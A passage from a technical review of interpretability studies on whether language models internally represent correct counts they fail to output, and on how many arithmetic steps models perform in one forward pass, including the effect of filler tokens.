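$$0.923 \times (1-0.704) \approx 27.3\%$$

of cases. The observed share was 25.2%. For OLMo-2-32B the expected share is 67.1% and the observed share 66.5%. The large number of such cases therefore follows from an accurate probe and an inaccurate model. This is what one would see if the hidden states always held the count and the errors arose elsewhere, but also if the probe read the length of the list.

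Ait Hou and colleagues accept that these totals prove little and rely on controls instead. On lists that the model got wrong, the probe read the true count 85% to 96% of the time, while always guessing the most common count would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. The probe therefore works on more than the easy lists, but neither this comparison nor their shuffled-label control shows whether it reads the count or the list's length. The probe's failure beyond its trained range, described earlier, is evidence only against the simplest way it could be reading position.

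Another control used a probe trained to predict the model's own answer. When the model was wrong, the probe predicted its answer only 40% to 76% of the time, so the true count seemed easier to read than the wrong answer. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a low probe score doesn't mean that the information is missing. Llama writes 11 as a single token, so its last hidden state fully determines the answer it gives, yet the probe recovered only 76% of Llama's wrong answers.

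Qwen writes 11 as two tokens, so at the last prompt token it needs to produce only the first "1". It picks the second digit in the next forward pass, where Qwen2.5-32B gave "2" a probability of 88.5% and the correct "1" 11.1%. A probe that reads the last prompt token reads the count before the model makes this mistake.

For letter counting, Datta and colleagues don't describe matching words by length. They answer doubts about the probe by saying that it never saw the test words in training, but it could still use word length as a cue. Acharya and colleagues' stricter tests do suggest that hidden states hold some letter information beyond such cues.

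The probe's accuracy of more than 80% is also not directly comparable with the model's 33%, because the model chose among 1, 2 and 3, while the probe's test included words without the letter. For a rare letter such as "q", the probe may have had to tell only 0 from 1. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy also dropped below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms, so some of the information may never get there. Datta and colleagues report that the count is equally present when the model is right and when it is wrong, but they don't give separate figures for the two cases.

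Garcia's design controls for length best. Its passages vary the number of cats, the number of other animals, the length and the spacing in every combination, so length alone is a poor predictor of the number of cats.

However, Garcia's first set of probes reads an average of the hidden states at every mention of the animal. The researcher has to find the mentions before taking the average, which is part of the task. The average can also reveal the count by itself. Suppose that a direction *u* marks the first mention of a cat, so that *u* · *h*₁ = 1, and is zero at every later mention. For *n* cats,

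$$u\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i=\frac{1}{n}$$

The average now depends on the number of cats, although no single hidden state does. This may be why the probe already had an R² of 0.977 at layer 0, close to its best value of 0.997.

Results from a separate probe address this objection. The probe read only the last token of the prompt in layer 2 and gave the right number for 96% of 300 new passages. With shuffled labels, the probes for Qwen3-8B had an R² of about zero. This is the best evidence in the four studies that a model can represent a count, not just a length, while giving the wrong answer.

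### Do late layers suppress the right answer?

Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to see when the wrong answer takes over. At each point in the network they measured

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{the model's answer}) - P(\text{the right answer})$$

over about 100 questions that the model got wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer raised this gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads in the last layer by 9 and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP raised it by about 7.5 points and the other late components did little. They call these components "negative circuits" because they reduce the chance of the right answer.

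The model got every question in this test wrong, so the gap between the probabilities of the wrong and right answers must end up positive. If the lens gives little probability to any number in earlier layers, the gap starts near zero and must rise somewhere. Suppose the right answer is "2", the lens gives 2% to both "1" and "2" in a middle layer, and the model ends with 60% for "1" and 30% for "2". The gap has grown by 30 percentage points, even though the probability of "2" has risen fifteenfold. A model that never counted and simply gave "1" a higher probability could produce the same pattern.

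Patching provides some more direct evidence. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the output of one late attention head from the clean prompt into the corrupted one made the right answer less likely. The study places this head in the final layer but labels it as layer 32, while the model has 36 layers. More importantly, the study did not test whether switching off the supposed suppressors improves accuracy. Late components may well push the model towards the wrong answer, but the study doesn't show that they override a right one.

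Venkatesh did try switching off the suspected component. In Llama-3.2-1B, the suspect is the MLP in layer 14 of 16. The table shows the number that the logit lens ranks highest before and after this MLP, and the model's answer with and without it:

| True count | Before the MLP | After the MLP | Normal answer | Answer with the MLP set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
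| 10 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The MLP turns 12 into 8 whatever the true count is. This supports the claim that it writes a fixed number, but not that it overwrites a correct one. The lens showed 12 for every list in the table, which is right only for a list of 12 words. Removing the MLP never corrected an error, and it made the one right answer wrong. For lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, it didn't change the answer. The lens can miss a count stored in other directions, but if the MLP were all that kept such a count from the output, removing it should have corrected some errors.

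The evidence from Llama-3.2-3B is better. This model answers 14 for lists of ten or more words, and two MLPs write that number, one in layer 22 and one in layer 26 of 28. The first of these lies at about 79% of the model's depth, outside the 85–93% range that Venkatesh emphasises. Changing the output of the second had these effects:

| True count | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
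| Answer with the MLP set to zero | 8 | 8 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Answer with the MLP set to an average | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

When this MLP's output is replaced with its average over lists of different words, the answer is right for 8, 9 and 11 words and off by one for the others. Some signal that rises with the length of the list therefore still reaches the output, though it could be the length itself. The average may also push answers towards 11, since the model answers 11 for ten different words.

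Venkatesh's other controls show that the MLP's effect depends on the format. With spaces between the words, the MLP in layer 26 raises the wrong answer's output score by 1.75 relative to the right answer's. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars, it instead raises the right answer's score by 2.1 to 4.1 relative to the wrong one's. When the question used "how many" instead of the original wording, the MLP still raised the wrong answer's relative score by 1.06, but the model answered 10, so the MLP is only one of several influences on the answer.

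In Llama-3.2-1B, the answer depends on what the list repeats. Ten repetitions of "cat", "the" or "X" also gave 8, but ten of "1" or "0" gave 10, and ten of "7" gave 9. Venkatesh concludes that the MLP has learned a response to lists of repeated words. That is plausible, but the test used only lists of ten, so it doesn't show whether the model counts digits or just has a different default answer for them.

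If late suppression has the same cause in different models, the same fix should work on more than one of them. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5, which reverses its effect at half strength. They chose the best layer using a random half of each model's failures on lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words, then measured the effect on the other half. The change corrected 20% of failures in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma-2-27B. Earlier tests had suggested about 70% for both families, but they used the same eight failures per model to choose the layer and to measure the effect, which can inflate the result.

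Even in Qwen, reversing a late MLP does not reliably fix the count. In Qwen2.5-32B, it corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182 correct ones. Adding the difference between the average hidden states for the true count and the wrong answer corrected up to 43% of failures in Qwen2.5-14B and 28% in Gemma. But a similar intervention in Gemma lowered accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists it had counted correctly. If a late MLP were simply blocking a correct count, reversing it should help far more often than it harms. These interventions seem instead to shift answers from one number the model often gives towards another.

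Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Their results show that this fix doesn't transfer, but the two models' mistakes weren't quite the same, given Gemma's bias toward 10. They had also predicted that the fix would hardly help a Mistral model of similar size, but it corrected 28% of that model's failures, so they can't yet tell in advance where it will work.

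### Can the output layer read the count?

Garcia looks for the cause in the output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token. A digit's score depends on how well its row matches the last hidden state. If the direction that encodes the count is at right angles to all the digit rows, moving the hidden state along that direction doesn't change the digits' scores.

Garcia measured this with the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For Qwen3-8B, the average size of the cosine between the probe's direction and the rows for numbers was 0.016. For random directions it was 0.013. That is close to what geometry predicts for two unrelated vectors of *d* numbers:

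$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} \approx 0.012 \quad\text{for } d=4096$$

Almost any two directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles, so a small cosine doesn't indicate a problem. Garcia replies that cosines are larger for information the model does express, and a probe for the next token reached 0.115. This is a fair control, but the result also depends on the kind of probe. A direction based on differences between the average hidden states for each count had a cosine of 0.038, about three times the random value.

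The misalignment also doesn't predict when the model miscounts. On the everyday passages, where Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time, the cosine was 0.015, about the same as on the questions it usually got wrong. When Garcia retrained the digit rows on counting examples, accuracy rose from 24.5% to 51.5%, but the cosine rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, still in the range Garcia describes as nearly at right angles. A small cosine can be enough for a correct answer if the part of the hidden state that holds the count is large, because a digit's score depends on size as well as direction.

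Garcia's main repair retrained just the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, a total of 36,864 weights. With the choice restricted to those digits, accuracy rose in all four tasks:

| Task | Before | After retraining nine rows | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
| Letters in a word | 49.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Adding two numbers | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Length of a list | 57.7% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

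The repair amounts to training another probe and installing it as the output layer, because nine retrained rows that score nine possible answers are a linear classifier on the last hidden state. It confirms that a linear readout can get the count from that state, but not that the original rows caused the errors. The same applies to the tests in which Garcia made the model give the probe's answer by adding a large bonus to the digit the probe chose.

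How well the new rows work also depends on the format. Rows trained on everyday passages scored 18.0% on the original questions, slightly less than the 20.7% before retraining. When the model was free to write any token, the rows trained on the original questions gave no right answers. In one such test, the unmodified model almost always wrote a digit within its first eight tokens and was right 25.5% of the time, but with the new rows it never wrote a digit that early.

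Retraining attention worked much better. Garcia used LoRA, a method that adds small trainable corrections to existing weight matrices, on the queries and values in every layer. This took 7.67 million trainable weights and raised accuracy in free writing to 83.1% on a mixture of three tasks, or about 96% when the model trained and was tested only on animals in passages. Garcia argues that the better attention weights carry the count into directions that the output layer can read. To test this, Garcia retrained other parts of the model once each. The last column gives the right digit's rank among all tokens at the last layer, where 1 is best:

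| Part retrained | Accuracy | Rank of the right digit |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and values | 63.5% | 9 |
| Queries only | 67.0% | 14 |
| Keys only | 49.5% | 1 |
| Values only | 68.0% | 229 |
| Attention output | 87.0% | 22 |
| MLPs | 96.0% | 3,384 |

The best rank in the table goes with the lowest accuracy and the worst rank with the highest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if accuracy depended on how readable the count is at the output. A rank of 3,384 after the last layer suggests that the model usually writes something else before the digit, so some of these may not be direct answers. Garcia interprets the MLP result as a general gain in ability, separate from the attention fix. A simpler interpretation of the whole table is that training on counting questions teaches a model to count in that format, whichever weights are trained.

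### How much of "the model knows" survives?

Saying that a model "knows" the count can mean that its hidden states contain the number, that its later layers could use the number, or that something stops them from using it. Garcia's last-token probe is good evidence for the first meaning when the model counts animals in a passage. For common and repeated words, the probes show that the hidden states contain something that increases as the list grows, but this could be the list's length rather than the count. For letters, the evidence is mixed because Datta and colleagues' probes don't control for length.

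None of the four probes shows that later layers could use the number. The running-count experiments come closer, because when Hasani and colleagues copied hidden states between lists, the model continued from the copied number. But Qwen2.5 usually counted those lists correctly, so these experiments can't show what happens when a model miscounts.

The idea that something stops the model from using a correct count has the least support. The strongest evidence for it comes from Llama-3.2-3B, where changing one late MLP brought the answers to within one of the right number. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same kind of change never corrected an error. Ait Hou and colleagues found that models have their own characteristic wrong answers. This behavioural finding doesn't depend on any probe and is the most secure result of the four studies. It suggests that models default to certain numbers when they are uncertain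 of the count, which could happen whether the count is missing, imprecise, or present but overridden.

When Ait Hou and colleagues had models list the items before giving the total, Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-2-32B got at least 97% right. The researchers take this as a sign that the models have a working method of counting but a bias in how they answer. But writing the list gives a model many more forward passes, so it may form the correct count only during those passes.

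Because format matters so much, a better test would copy the hidden states from a question that Qwen3-8B gets wrong into the kind of everyday passage in which it usually counts correctly. The two texts should have the same length but different numbers of cats. If the model then gave the true count from the first question, its own layers would have read a number that it had failed to output. If it gave the original wrong answer or the passage's own count, the model probably can't use the number that the probe reads.

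## How many steps of arithmetic can a model take before its first output token?

The best language models can sometimes add a dozen two-digit numbers without writing anything first. But very large models get a chain of four mixed operations wrong more than half the time. Researchers have studied how accurate these answers are more thoroughly than how models compute them.

### Ways to finish a chain in one pass

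To work out "3 + 5 − 2 + 4 =", a person gets 8, then 6, then 10. A model could store the 8 and the 6 at positions before the equals sign. The minus sign comes after 3 and 5, so the hidden state there can hold 8. At the second plus sign, the model can subtract 2 from that 8 and store 6. It then only has to add 6 and 4 at the equals sign.

Alternatively, the model could do all the arithmetic at the answer position, here the equals sign. Attention heads would copy the four numbers and their signs there, and successive layers would compute 8, 6 and 10.

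Both methods take about one layer per step. Storing results at earlier tokens doesn't avoid this, because the model can use the 8 at the second plus sign only in a layer after the one that computed it.

Instead of working through this sum step by step, a model could add all four signed numbers at once. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, in theory, a fixed number of layers is enough to add a list of numbers. The model could also combine neighbours in pairs, turning 3 + 5 into 8 and −2 + 4 into +2, and then add the results.

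| Method | What probes should find | What patching should do |
|---|---|---|
| Partial sums at earlier positions | 8 at the minus sign and, in a later layer, 6 at the second plus sign | Changing 8 to 9 at the minus sign gives 11 |
| Successive layers at the answer position | 8, then 6, then 10 at the equals sign | Changing 6 to 7 at the equals sign gives 11; late changes at earlier positions do nothing |
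| Neighbours in pairs | 8 for the first pair and +2 for the second, but no 6 | Changing +2 to +3 gives 11 |
| All at once | The four inputs and 10, with nothing in between | Only changes to the inputs or the total have an effect |

A probe can mislead here by doing the addition itself. Suppose that a hidden state *h* holds 3 along a direction *u* and 5 along a direction *v* at right angles to it, and that the model has never added them. A linear probe can still read

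$$(u+v)\cdot h = 3+5 = 8$$

A stricter test is to try to swap the 3 alone, as Feucht and colleagues did with the starting month. If the state holds only the sum, the swap should fail.

### How far direct answers get

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *States Hidden in Hidden States*, asked models to add several two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Smaller models could often add two or three numbers but almost never five. Larger models were right more than half the time with up to five, and the most advanced could sometimes add 15 numbers.

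Longer chains get harder when each step involves more than an addition. In the task used in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the model looks up a value at each step and adds it to a total. Without chain of thought, the frontier models of 2025 could do only a few of these steps, and even the biggest failed to multiply two matrices. The paper treats the limit on additions as one that later training could remove.

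More recent tests use chains in which each operation depends on the one before:

- Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", where every result is a single digit.
- Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used small systems of equations. For example, if *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21, what is 3*y* − 79? The steps are 102, 81, 243 and 164.
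- Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, used problems with five to seven nested operations, a design they took from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. They also tested multiplication of four-digit numbers.

| Problem | Model | Direct answers correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operations on single digits | Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | Kudo and colleagues |
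| Four operations, two of them multiplications | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Four operations, two of them multiplications | Kimi K2 | 18% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Four operations, two of them multiplications | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Five to seven nested operations | Qwen3.5-397B | Near 0% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| One four-digit multiplication | Qwen3.5-397B | 91% | Baherwani and colleagues |

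The models, prompts and sizes of numbers differ, so these rows don't show exactly how much accuracy falls with each extra step. The two results for Qwen3.5-397B are the most informative comparison. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 products of digits, which a model can compute in parallel because none depends on another. With nested operations, the inner result is needed before the outer operation can be computed. The difference between the two results therefore fits a limit on dependent steps better than a limit on the total number of operations, although the model may also have seen far more multiplication in training.

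### Partial sums at the plus signs

Chen and colleagues think that models store partial sums as they read. To test this, they trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen-72B at each plus sign and at the equals sign. Each probe chose among ten possible sums, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table gives the best accuracy in two parts of the network, in per cent:

| Layers | Second plus sign | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Equals sign |
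|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 92 | 92 | 92 | 87 | 75 |
| Later layers | 100 | 99 | 74 | 62 | 37 |

In the later layers, the sum becomes harder for the probes to read as the chain gets longer, which is consistent with the model's falling accuracy. When the probes had to identify every digit of a three-digit sum, their accuracy dropped sharply after the second plus sign.

When Chen and colleagues told the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple", sums were as easy to read as before in the first ten layers but much harder to read in the later ones. They conclude that the early layers do the arithmetic automatically and the later layers redo it to suit the task.

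A simpler explanation for the early-layer results is that attention heads gather the numbers and the probe adds them. Most of these probes were small neural networks with a hidden layer, which makes it easier for them to do the addition. Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out with formulas that end in a subtraction, and found that probe accuracy at the second operator barely changed. But by that point the model has read only the first two numbers and the plus sign between them. The value is still a plain sum, so the test can't show whether the model is calculating the formula or only collecting its numbers.

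Another experiment tested whether Qwen-72B can use what it stores at an operator. In "3 + 5 + 2 + 4 =", the experiment blocked every token after the second plus sign from attending to anything before that sign. Information about 3 and 5 could then reach the answer only through the hidden state at the second plus sign. The model could still add up many lists of one-digit numbers, though its accuracy fell significantly.

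The model can therefore pass the information it needs through one position. But that position could hold 3 and 5 separately instead of their sum, 8, and the model may not use it when it can attend to the numbers directly.

### When sub-answers appear

Kudo and colleagues mainly studied models that write out their steps. They trained a separate linear probe for every variable, token position and layer, and no expression such as "2+3" appeared in both the training and test problems. While Qwen2.5-7B processed "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", the best probe predicted B correctly only 51% of the time and A only 18%. The probe for A probably just output the most common answer, since five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8%. Once the model began to write its steps, probes predicted both values perfectly.

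Activation patching gave consistent results. When Kudo and colleagues replaced the hidden states for an equation in the problem with those from another problem, the final answer rarely changed as predicted, but replacing the states for the written steps often changed it. They conclude that the model works out its answer while it writes.

Yet how much the model works out beforehand depends on how soon it needs the result. Kudo and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B examples with shorter answers. The table shows the best probe accuracy while the model was still reading the problem, in per cent:

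| What the examples tell the model to write | B | A |
|---|---|---|
| Every step in full | 51 | 18 |
| Only the results, "B=5, A=6" | 70 | 35 |
| Only the final answer, "A=6" | 69 | 41 |

The problems are the same in all three rows, so a model that must answer quickly seems to do more of the calculation while reading. The first row therefore doesn't show that the model can't calculate before it writes.

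For direct answers, probe accuracy rose to 79% for B and 81% for A once the model had started on "A=6". No position reached the 90% that Kudo and colleagues required, and they suggest that when a model can't solve a problem, its hidden states may not hold the sub-answers in a linear form. But the model was right only 78% of the time, so a probe for the final answer was unlikely to reach 90%. They also report no patching for direct answers, so although the sub-answer B can be decoded fairly well before a direct answer, this experiment doesn't show that the model uses it.

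### Combining steps in pairs

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested the methods above on a task where the order of the instructions matters. Their models read up to 100 instructions for rearranging three or five objects and had to give the current arrangement after each one. A model can't simply pool these instructions, because swapping the first and second objects and then the second and third gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in reverse order.

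It can combine neighbouring instructions, though. If *h* at position *i* and layer *l* stands for the net effect of a stretch of instructions, the rule is

$$h_{i,l} = h_{i-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{i,\,l-1}$$

The product of two stretches of instructions is the result of applying the earlier stretch and then the later one. The length of a stretch doubles with each layer, so seven layers cover 128 instructions. A model that took one instruction per layer would need 100 layers for 100 instructions, and most of Li and colleagues' models started from Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers.

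The same method would shorten Brauer and colleagues' equations. Substituting *y* = 2*x* − 21 into 3*y* − 79 gives 6*x* − 142, which is again 164 when *x* = 51. A model could combine the rules this way without first working out *y*.

Li and colleagues found strong evidence of this doubling. They changed the first instruction, then, one layer at a time, restored the original hidden states from the start of the text up to some position. The length they had to restore to recover the original answer grew roughly exponentially with the layer's depth. Probes at deeper layers could also read the current order for exponentially longer sequences. Some models also used a shortcut, first computing whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. The researchers found no evidence that any model went through the instructions one by one.

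The researchers caution that a model using this method must show these patterns, but the patterns don't prove that it uses the method. They also trained the models specifically for this task, with a correct answer at every position. Their results show that models can be trained to do more than one step per layer, but a general language model may handle "3 + 5 − 2 + 4" differently. Even the trained models' accuracy dropped steeply on sequences much longer than those in training.

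### Running the same layers again

If depth limits the number of steps, a looped model should take more steps when it runs its layers more times. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for these extra steps in Huginn-3.5B, which repeats a group of four layers. With 16 repetitions, a token passes through 68 layers.

The model answered only 19% of direct arithmetic problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 correctly. Lu and colleagues therefore chose 67 problems that it had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. If the model worked through 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, the logit lens should favour 6 first and 7 some repetitions later. Instead, both digits rose quickly in the first few repetitions, and the final answer generally ranked higher than the intermediate result. In most examples, their ranks swapped at around the sixth repetition.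 Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer using the intermediate result, but they didn't test this.

This is weak evidence against hidden steps, because the lens was unreliable in this model. After the last layer of the group, it showed unrelated words such as "friendships". It showed digits when the researchers first passed the same hidden state through the model's two closing layers. They did no activation patching and accept that the model may take steps these tools can't detect.

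Huginn's accuracy also suggests that looping adds little. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its accuracy when answering directly rose from 3.1% with 4 repetitions to 4.9% with 32, and more repetitions didn't help. With written steps, it got 24.9% right. Huginn may not have learned to use its extra depth, so we can't infer much from these results about what a better-trained looped model could do.

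### Filler tokens

Another way to give a model more computation before it answers is to put meaningless tokens between the question and the answer. In 2024, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* reported that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from this on common benchmarks, but left open whether larger models would.

Several later models benefit from extra tokens before the answer, without special training. Brauer and colleagues report that in Greenblatt's tests, 300 tokens of counting ("1 2 3 …") raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Greenblatt also found that repeating the question helps.

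Brauer and colleagues' own tests, published in July 2026, used models with downloadable weights. Each prompt included five worked examples with the same filler:

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two facts added together | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Two facts added together | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
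| Two facts added together | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but scrambled sequences helped less. Very long filler brought no further gain and eventually reduced accuracy. When Kimi K2.5 wrote the filler itself, 25 counting tokens also raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

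The effect is less consistent in Baherwani and colleagues' study of 13 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Many models improved, by up to 13 percentage points, but the best filler depended on the model, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. The fillers that helped Qwen3-235B most with multiplication when the prompt had no examples lowered its accuracy when the prompt had ten. No filler helped that model on problems with five to seven nested operations, where its accuracy was already very low.

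### What empty tokens could add

A dot carries no information about the question, but its position has its own hidden state in every layer. Attention heads can copy the question there, and the MLPs can work on it. The model could hold the first fact at one dot while looking up the second at another, then collect both at the answer position. Dots make the network wider but, unlike written steps, no deeper, because a result that forms at a dot in layer 20 is available to other positions only from layer 21 onwards.

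Brauer and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, the answer position put up to 15.8% of its attention on the question. With 100 filler dots, this fell to 3–4% in the same layer, while 18% went to the dots, which themselves attended to the question. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is expected because the causal mask prevents those positions from attending to the question.

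They then applied the logit lens to 500 systems of equations. Without filler, the intermediate values and then the answer appeared at the answer position in successively later layers. This is what we would expect if successive layers at that position do the steps, and it is the clearest sign in a large model that they do. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order across layers but were spread over the dots. The order also suggests that the model doesn't combine the two rules first, although a lens can only show values that resemble output tokens.

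When the model failed to add two facts, both facts were usually still readable at the dots but their sum was not, so its difficulty was in adding the facts rather than remembering them.

To test whether the answer depends on the dots, Brauer and colleagues replaced the keys and values at those positions with ones from another question, whose system had the same arithmetic but a different value of *y*. The other question's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place among the possible tokens. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases, but it became the other question's answer in only 6%. The dots therefore carry information that pushes the model towards a particular answer, but other positions must carry much of it too.

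Baherwani and colleagues warn that extra computation may not explain every gain from filler tokens, because inserting them also changes positions and attention. In one test of Qwen3-235B, filler improved multiplication even when the filler tokens couldn't attend to any earlier text, so the computation at those tokens couldn't have used the question. Filler can also change how a model responds. Lists of animals or fruits made Qwen3.5-397B stop using the short answer format and reduced its multiplication accuracy to almost zero.

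### Counting in parts

Splitting a long list into parts should help a model count, as pairing helps with a chain, because it can count the parts in parallel. The running counts that Hasani and colleagues found can restart with a new group of items. In Qwen2.5 7B, a count of nine formed by about layer 16 of 28. At roughly 1.4 layers for each further item, counting 36 items in one list would take more than 50 layers, but four groups of nine could each be counted by about layer 16.

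The model would then have about 12 layers left to add 9 + 9 + 9 + 9. Smaller models struggle to add four or five numbers when they answer directly, so this last step could still fail. If the model instead wrote down the four totals, it could add them in later passes, each using all its layers. This would take far less writing than the item-by-item lists that Shan and colleagues studied.
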